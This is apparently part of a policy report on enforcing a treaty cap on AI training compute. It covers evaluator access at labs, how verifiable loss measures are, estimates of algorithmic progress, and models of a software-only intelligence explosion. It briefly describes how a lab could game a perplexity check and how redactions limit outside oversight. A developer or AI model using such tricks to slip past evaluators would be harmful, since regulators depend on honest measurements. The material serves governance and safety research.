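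Perplexity looks like the easiest of these to check, since it is a single number that a computer can calculate the same way each time. Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare it directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. This works because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shape of its curve with OpenAI's. Measuring the loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the difference in units, but labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

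A lab could also cheat easily. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives some of the correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. This trick would be obvious, but a lab might find a subtler one. To catch it, an evaluator would need to study the model itself and perhaps how the lab trained it.

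Both Amodei and Kaplan therefore rely on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Six people from the non-profit METR have such access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

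This is much better than relying on a company's own account, and evaluators could check things that satellite images and sales records can't show. But they still depend on the company's cooperation. When METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, the public version left out some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. That information may be commercially sensitive, but it is also what a government would most want to know when setting a limit on the pace of development.

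Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep the companies willing to work with them. The state's expert panel suggests that officials could assign the evaluators instead. Companies can shape written risk reports even more easily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 in addition to its existing safety policy.

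A regulator with legal powers could overcome many of these problems within one country by demanding records, choosing the evaluators and punishing companies that lie. Rival countries would find it much harder to grant each other the extra access. The United States and China might each let the other's inspectors count chips in a data centre, but measuring perplexity or ECI would also mean letting them test the most advanced models. Checking for tricks could mean showing them how those models work, and Anthropic keeps its model architecture secret even from METR.

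Limits on capability also apply only to developers a government already knows about. A secret project would not report its loss or invite evaluators in, so someone would first have to find it, most likely by looking for its chips. A government could still combine the two methods, tracking large clusters to learn who might be building a frontier model and then testing their models to decide what they may do next.

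## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

A limit on training compute gets weaker every year unless governments lower it. The yearly reductions in required compute mentioned so far run from threefold, which Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty, to sixtyfold, the top of the range Barnett cites. Under a fixed limit, a capability that now needs ten times the permitted compute will become possible after about two years at the threefold rate, and after less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

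Researchers get such different numbers partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is how much the compute needed to match an existing capability falls over time. Frontier progress is how much more capability the leading developers can get from the same compute as their methods improve. Catching up is usually easier, because the leader has already found out what works. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because measuring it properly requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone ever gave it.

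### Predicting text, 2012 to 2023

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. For each one, they looked at how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard equation for the loss of a language model:

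loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data than it has, and that each of these effective amounts grows by a fixed percentage a year. They estimated the two percentages by fitting them to the 231 results. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth factor for effective compute.

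The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Anson Ho, the first author of this work, later updated the data and gave a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 64, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Ho also worries about the equation's assumption that all labs are equally skilled at any given date. The labs with the most compute may also have the best methods, so gains from compute can be counted as gains from better methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. The study covers only pretraining and ends before developers began training models to reason at length.

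### Benchmarks in place of perplexity

For their sixfold estimate, Ho and colleagues switched in 2025 from predicting text to benchmarks, which pick up some of the gains from later stages of training. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI's ECI uses the same approach. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

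Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They found three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series, with an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is therefore

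e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from 12 models. Taken separately, the first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Its larger models gained less from their extra compute, so better methods account for more of the industry's improvement in the equation. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

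They left out distilled models because their FLOP counts omit the compute used to train their teachers. That makes sense for studying the frontier, but a government that wants to know what a small developer could build would want to include them, since the small developer doesn't have to train the teacher.

### Catching up with a model that exists

Scher measured catch-up progress more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He compared models from 2023 to 2025 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute for that level.

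The median of these slopes was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was almost 60-fold. He expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

A simpler check compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model came out, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes many more tokens before it answers, and the compute those extra tokens take each time someone uses it offsets some of the saving in training.

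Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the sixfold estimate, objected that Scher's result depended heavily on a few inefficient models. Shah named Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Almost any competent lab that later matched such a model would seem to have made a large gain in efficiency. Shah suggested giving one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

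Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. No line runs through more than eight models, some run through only two, and one level of capability gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

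Despite their argument, Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall twentyfold in one year, and Shah predicted about thirteenfold. Shah thinks benchmarks overstate the gain, partly because developers increasingly train for them, but agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. The median of 16 therefore seems a better guide than the 60 in Scher's title.

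### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates are inferred from models that companies happened to release. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains in experiments by training small language models with and without particular inventions and measuring how much compute each invention saved.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed for a given capability by less than a factor of two. Together, the inventions, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so they partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test themselves, such as better data and models that use only some of their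 parameters for each token. This brought the total to only about 76-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, where even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divided compute between parameters and training text, also matters more in large runs and added a factor of 3.7. All the changes together gave a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

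This changes what the yearly rates mean. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times greater at the size of 2025's training runs than at the size of 2018's. A lab that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger models would appear to have improved its algorithms tenfold by 2025. If a government had frozen the size of the lab's training runs, that gain would never have appeared.

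Small developers also benefit less from better algorithms than the usual figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over the same length of time.

In September 2026, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported another set of small-scale experiments. They combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks fell 1.57-fold a year (range 1.49 to 1.65). Better data contributed more than better models. Patel and Han suggest that their figure is well below threefold partly because some methods help only in bigger runs. They also had no access to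 the labs' private data and methods.

Neither experiment directly shows what happens in a frontier model. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate their LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023's scale. Over that range, a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the estimate. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept improving in the past year or so without much growth in training compute, which scale alone doesn't explain well.

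The findings on scale give only limited reassurance about a ban at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size is nearly 80 times as large as the 2023 run in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so a developer working just below the limit would already get most of the benefit of the Transformer and of Chinchilla scaling. The findings are more reassuring about people with a few consumer graphics cards, and they also suggest that progress would slow if nobody could build bigger models.

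*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. A fixed limit on compute would then eventually limit what any algorithm could achieve, even one designed by automated researchers. The experiments show a tendency in that direction but are far from establishing that compute imposes such a hard limit.

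### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023's scale | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the assumed slope |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
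| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher) | Benchmarks, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The estimates vary largely as one would expect. The lowest come from small-scale pretraining with public methods. Estimates are higher when researchers include benchmarks that reward later training, and higher still when they measure catch-up and count distilled models. The period studied may matter too, since reasoning models arrived only in late 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Some of that gain came from using more compute for each answer.

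The choice of benchmark can also change the estimate. Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice questions, and they expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers. The choice of baseline can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

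Amodei's guess of fourfold a year probably covers a broader mix of improvements, including software that keeps chips busy. Byrnes suspects that some of these get counted twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys many more and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, the lab might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But someone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. Byrnes also finds the total hard to believe, since fourfold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, but Amodei may have meant only the current rate.

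Ho, writing for Epoch AI, looked at most of this evidence and gave a best guess of about a tenfold fall per year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Ho admits that this rate is hard to reconcile with what researchers have actually invented. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better data could explain some of the gap. Another comparison suggests a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge.

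A plausible range for planning is about 3 to 16. The higher end is more likely for developers who are catching up and can learn from a stronger model.

### Training compute and price

Another widely reported figure, a 13-fold fall each year, is for the price of using AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an example from Roodman's report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question.

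A limit on training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not dollars. The price of an answer also depends on the cost of chips, the number of tokens the model uses and the seller's profit. A cheaper chip lowers the price without changing the number of FLOP needed to train a model.

Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions. A company that expects to serve many customers may train a small model on much more text than would be efficient for training alone. Training then takes more FLOP, but the finished model is cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier developers use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

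The price has also fallen unevenly. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the decline slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later. Those rates equal about 75-fold and just under 5-fold a year, so the average of 13-fold a year doesn't show how much the decline slowed. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated to earlier years.

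A fall in the compute needed to run a model still matters to a ban, because it lets someone run more copies of a dangerous model on the same hidden chips. But it doesn't show how soon they could train one.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that a treaty bans runs above 10^24. By the earlier formula for a fixed limit, with r again standing for the yearly fall in the compute needed, the capability will fit under it after

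years = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

The table also gives the time until the capability needs less than 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI's draft allows without oversight and 16 H100s could perform in about a week.

| Fall per year (r) | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

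The dispute over whether the rate is 3 or 60 matters less than the gap between them, because a rate twenty times higher shortens the time by less than a factor of four. At any rate between 3 and 16, the main limit in the draft treaty would stop protecting against this capability within about two to four years.

Governments could lower the limit each year to keep the margin at a hundredfold. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the limit after five years would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in three days. At sixfold a year, the same chips would reach the limit in a little over two hours, and at 16-fold in a minute. No inspector could police a training run that takes a minute, so at the higher rates, lowering the limit annually would keep it enforceable for only a few extra years.

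These figures assume a constant rate, which can't continue forever. At 60-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take fewer than 2 × 10^8 in ten years, less than a billion-parameter language model uses to produce a single token. Even at sixfold a year, one H100 could by then train a model as capable as today's frontier model in about half an hour, which is hard to believe. Nobody knows whether the fast rates will slow before or after the compute needed falls below 10^24 FLOP.

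The calculation also assumes that methods improve equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption in 2025 because they had too little data to test it. If some methods work well only in runs of 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed will fall more slowly as it approaches the limit.

The starting point for superintelligence is also unknown. Anthropic's 2026 models show that 10^26 is a realistic figure for some of today's best systems, but superintelligence might take a thousand times as much. That would add 6.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 3.9 years if it falls sixfold and 2.5 years if it falls 16-fold.

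### Past rates under a ban

Every estimate comes from a period when companies were free to build larger models. Under a ban, gains from using the same method at a larger scale would stop, and researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

Catch-up progress would probably slow the most for abilities that no existing model has. Scher's catch-up rates describe developers following someone who has already succeeded. If a ban held, nobody would have built a superintelligence, so developers couldn't copy its methods or train a smaller model on its outputs. Frontier rates such as threefold or sixfold are therefore a better starting point for superintelligence than 16-fold or 60-fold. The catch-up rates still apply in full to dangerous abilities that some model already has, such as finding security holes.

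Other changes could make the compute requirement fall faster. Researchers who could no longer build bigger models would have more reason to work on efficiency, unless the treaty banned that work too. Labs may already know methods they haven't published. AI is also doing more of the research, and existing models could continue it under a ban on new training runs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to its long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

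Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data end in 2023, before any of this acceleration, so their threefold rate is a risky basis for the draft treaty. If governments lowered the limit threefold a year while methods improved tenfold a year, a hundredfold margin would shrink to ninefold after two years and be gone after four.

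## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes large amounts of compute

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the important discoveries take large clusters, a cap on chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as the training of big models, and the cap would stay effective longer than past rates of progress suggest. If a few chips are enough, algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap.

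### The experiments behind 36 inventions

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute went into developing 36 inventions that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each invention, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train all the researchers' models, and noted the speed of their hardware. The table gives six examples, with hardware speed converted into an equivalent number of H100s.

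| Invention | Purpose | Total FLOP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW, 2018 | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
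| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up the Transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. One H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in less than two days. A quarter of the 36 inventions took almost no compute because they make the same calculation run faster, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the answer is the same. Some of these still need many chips for a short test, as ZeRO did.

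Researchers could still have made about half of the inventions if they had been limited to 8 H100s, or to the total FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The paper draws a similar conclusion about American export controls, since rival countries already have enough chips for this kind of work. MIRI's draft treaty, which Barnett later co-wrote, would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored, but it would also restrict research.

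These totals leave out failed projects, the earlier research that each invention built on, and later tests in bigger models. But some of the totals are so small that they would stay small even after a large correction. If a hundred failed projects of the same size had come before the Transformer, 16 H100s could still have done all the work in about 12 days.

More recent algorithms have taken more compute to develop. Among those whose development used a measurable amount of FLOP, the FLOP used per algorithm rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical algorithm will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, so a cap below that level might slow research. However, researchers had more chips each year and may have used more compute than they needed. With fewer chips, they would probably run smaller experiments,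 drop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take less compute to find.

The sample also comes from two developers that published their methods. It can't show what the leading American labs have found in secret or how much compute it takes to improve reinforcement learning.

### Methods that pay off mainly in large models

Barnett counts every invention equally, though a few have mattered far more than the rest. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated how much each of several inventions had saved, using a measure called compute-equivalent gain:

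gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Sanderson and colleagues estimated how much more compute an older method would need to match a newer one's performance. They put this gain at 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and about 7 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They call these inventions compute-dependent because most of the benefit comes in large models. Others, such as FlashAttention, are compute-independent and help models of any size.

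The researchers tested the distinction by training small models based on GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. This fits the theory, but even the larger models were too small for those methods to show a real benefit. The classification therefore rests mostly on other researchers' published work.

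Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress by making the biggest advances harder to discover and check. The controls wouldn't stop progress, because compute-independent improvements would continue.

But a method can help mainly in large models and still show promise in small ones, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. The Transformer, the most valuable compute-dependent invention, showed a very large advantage in experiments that almost any cap on compute would allow. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain from the original machine translation experiments, where a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10^19. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19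 FLOP, matched a system that had used 1.2 × 10^21. An H100 could train that larger Transformer in little more than a day.

Mixture-of-experts models fit Josephson's argument better. Their largest gains come in training runs above 10^23 FLOP. At a quarter of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take most of a year to do that much computation. But researchers had shown some benefit in much smaller models by 2017.

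Tom Davidson, who has written about whether compute could hold back automated research, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that what a leading lab calls a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If experiments of that size are necessary, a cap of 16 chips would seriously hamper research. The historical record has too few independent examples to settle the disagreement, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances Josephson's team found were the Transformer and its derivatives.

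### Trading researchers for chips

Economists study this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs. K is research compute, and L is labour, which includes any AI systems that can do a researcher's job:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

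γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows some results when both inputs have equal weight and research effort starts at 1.

| σ | 100 times the labour, same compute | Same labour, 1/100 of the compute | 100 times the labour, 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
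| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.3 | 26 |

With a σ of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would only double the research effort, and no number of researchers could raise it further. If governments took away most of the chips, extra researchers could not make up for the loss, whereas with a σ of 2 they could more than make up for it.

The value of σ is also central to the debate about a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress gets faster and faster without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement in algorithms as

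yearly improvement in A ∝ A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. φ reflects how past progress affects the difficulty of finding new ideas, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort, so an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But if φ were that high, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

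Some evidence suggests that the easier condition holds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. Returns above 1 mean that AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The same paper calls the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over tasks from human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion apply only if labs have enough chips to test their ideas.

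### Two opposite estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period, while researchers did not. If compute can easily replace researchers, labs should have responded by using much more of it per employee, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

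The two economists then tried a different measure of compute. As frontier models grow, a lab may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute for training frontier models

The factor x is larger if researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than a frontier run. By this measure, compute has become more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if they could not do without it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model does not allow negative values, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

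Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They come from only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's research used far more compute than its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but they could be badly wrong if it changed. The second estimate is more vulnerable because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data.

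The first estimate has better data behind it. However, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation reversed the result, when it should have made no difference if that version of the model were right.

A treaty's effect on the search for better algorithms also depends on whether it limits each training run or all the compute a lab has. Even if near-frontier experiments are essential, a limit on the size of training runs could let labs do more of them, because the frontier would stop moving while the labs kept their chips. At a quarter of peak speed, 700,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP every minute. MIRI's draft allows runs up to that size without oversight, and a lab could learn a lot from more than a thousand of them a day. To slow discovery, governments would have to limit the total compute for research or restrict the research itself.

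### A model in which progress follows compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that compute for experiments is the only input that matters for finding better algorithms, the opposite extreme from easy substitution. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

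In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Over time, the algorithms improve at a rate of

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If governments froze both, each further percentage gain in efficiency would take longer than the last.

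The model implies long delays even without a treaty. OpenAI's spending forecasts suggest that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. On that path, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

As a check, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as their model predicts. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption behind the long delays, that discovering better algorithms takes compute.

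The researchers acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion. When they add human labour to the model in an appendix, progress slows in proportion to compute only if growth in the labour supply slows too. That might be a reasonable assumption for human researchers, whom labs hire as they buy chips, but better algorithms could keep increasing the supply of AI labour on the same chips.

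### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

Anthropic's recent record is the best evidence so far of what happens when AI does much of the research. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimates, in findings thezvi quotes, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that growth in training compute, which may have continued, did not speed up enough to explain the change.

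METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR also thinks other causes probably played a role in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*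 (2026) found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models.

Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would help show how much discovery depends on compute. Sam McCandlish said publicly that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, KSL reports.

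METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if METR is right, a company that has enough compute while buying it on a huge scale could run short under a cap.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

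software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and chips for experiments grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. That would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration. Chips for experiments would explain much of the rest, and governments could restrict those chips.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent roughly $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. It spent $4.1 billion on developing models in all of 2025. The two categories don't match exactly. Compute was also already growing before 2025, so only growth beyond the earlier pace could help explain an acceleration.

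In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, that would make software progress almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate for capabilities. Doubling the pace would require labour to become about 3.5 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

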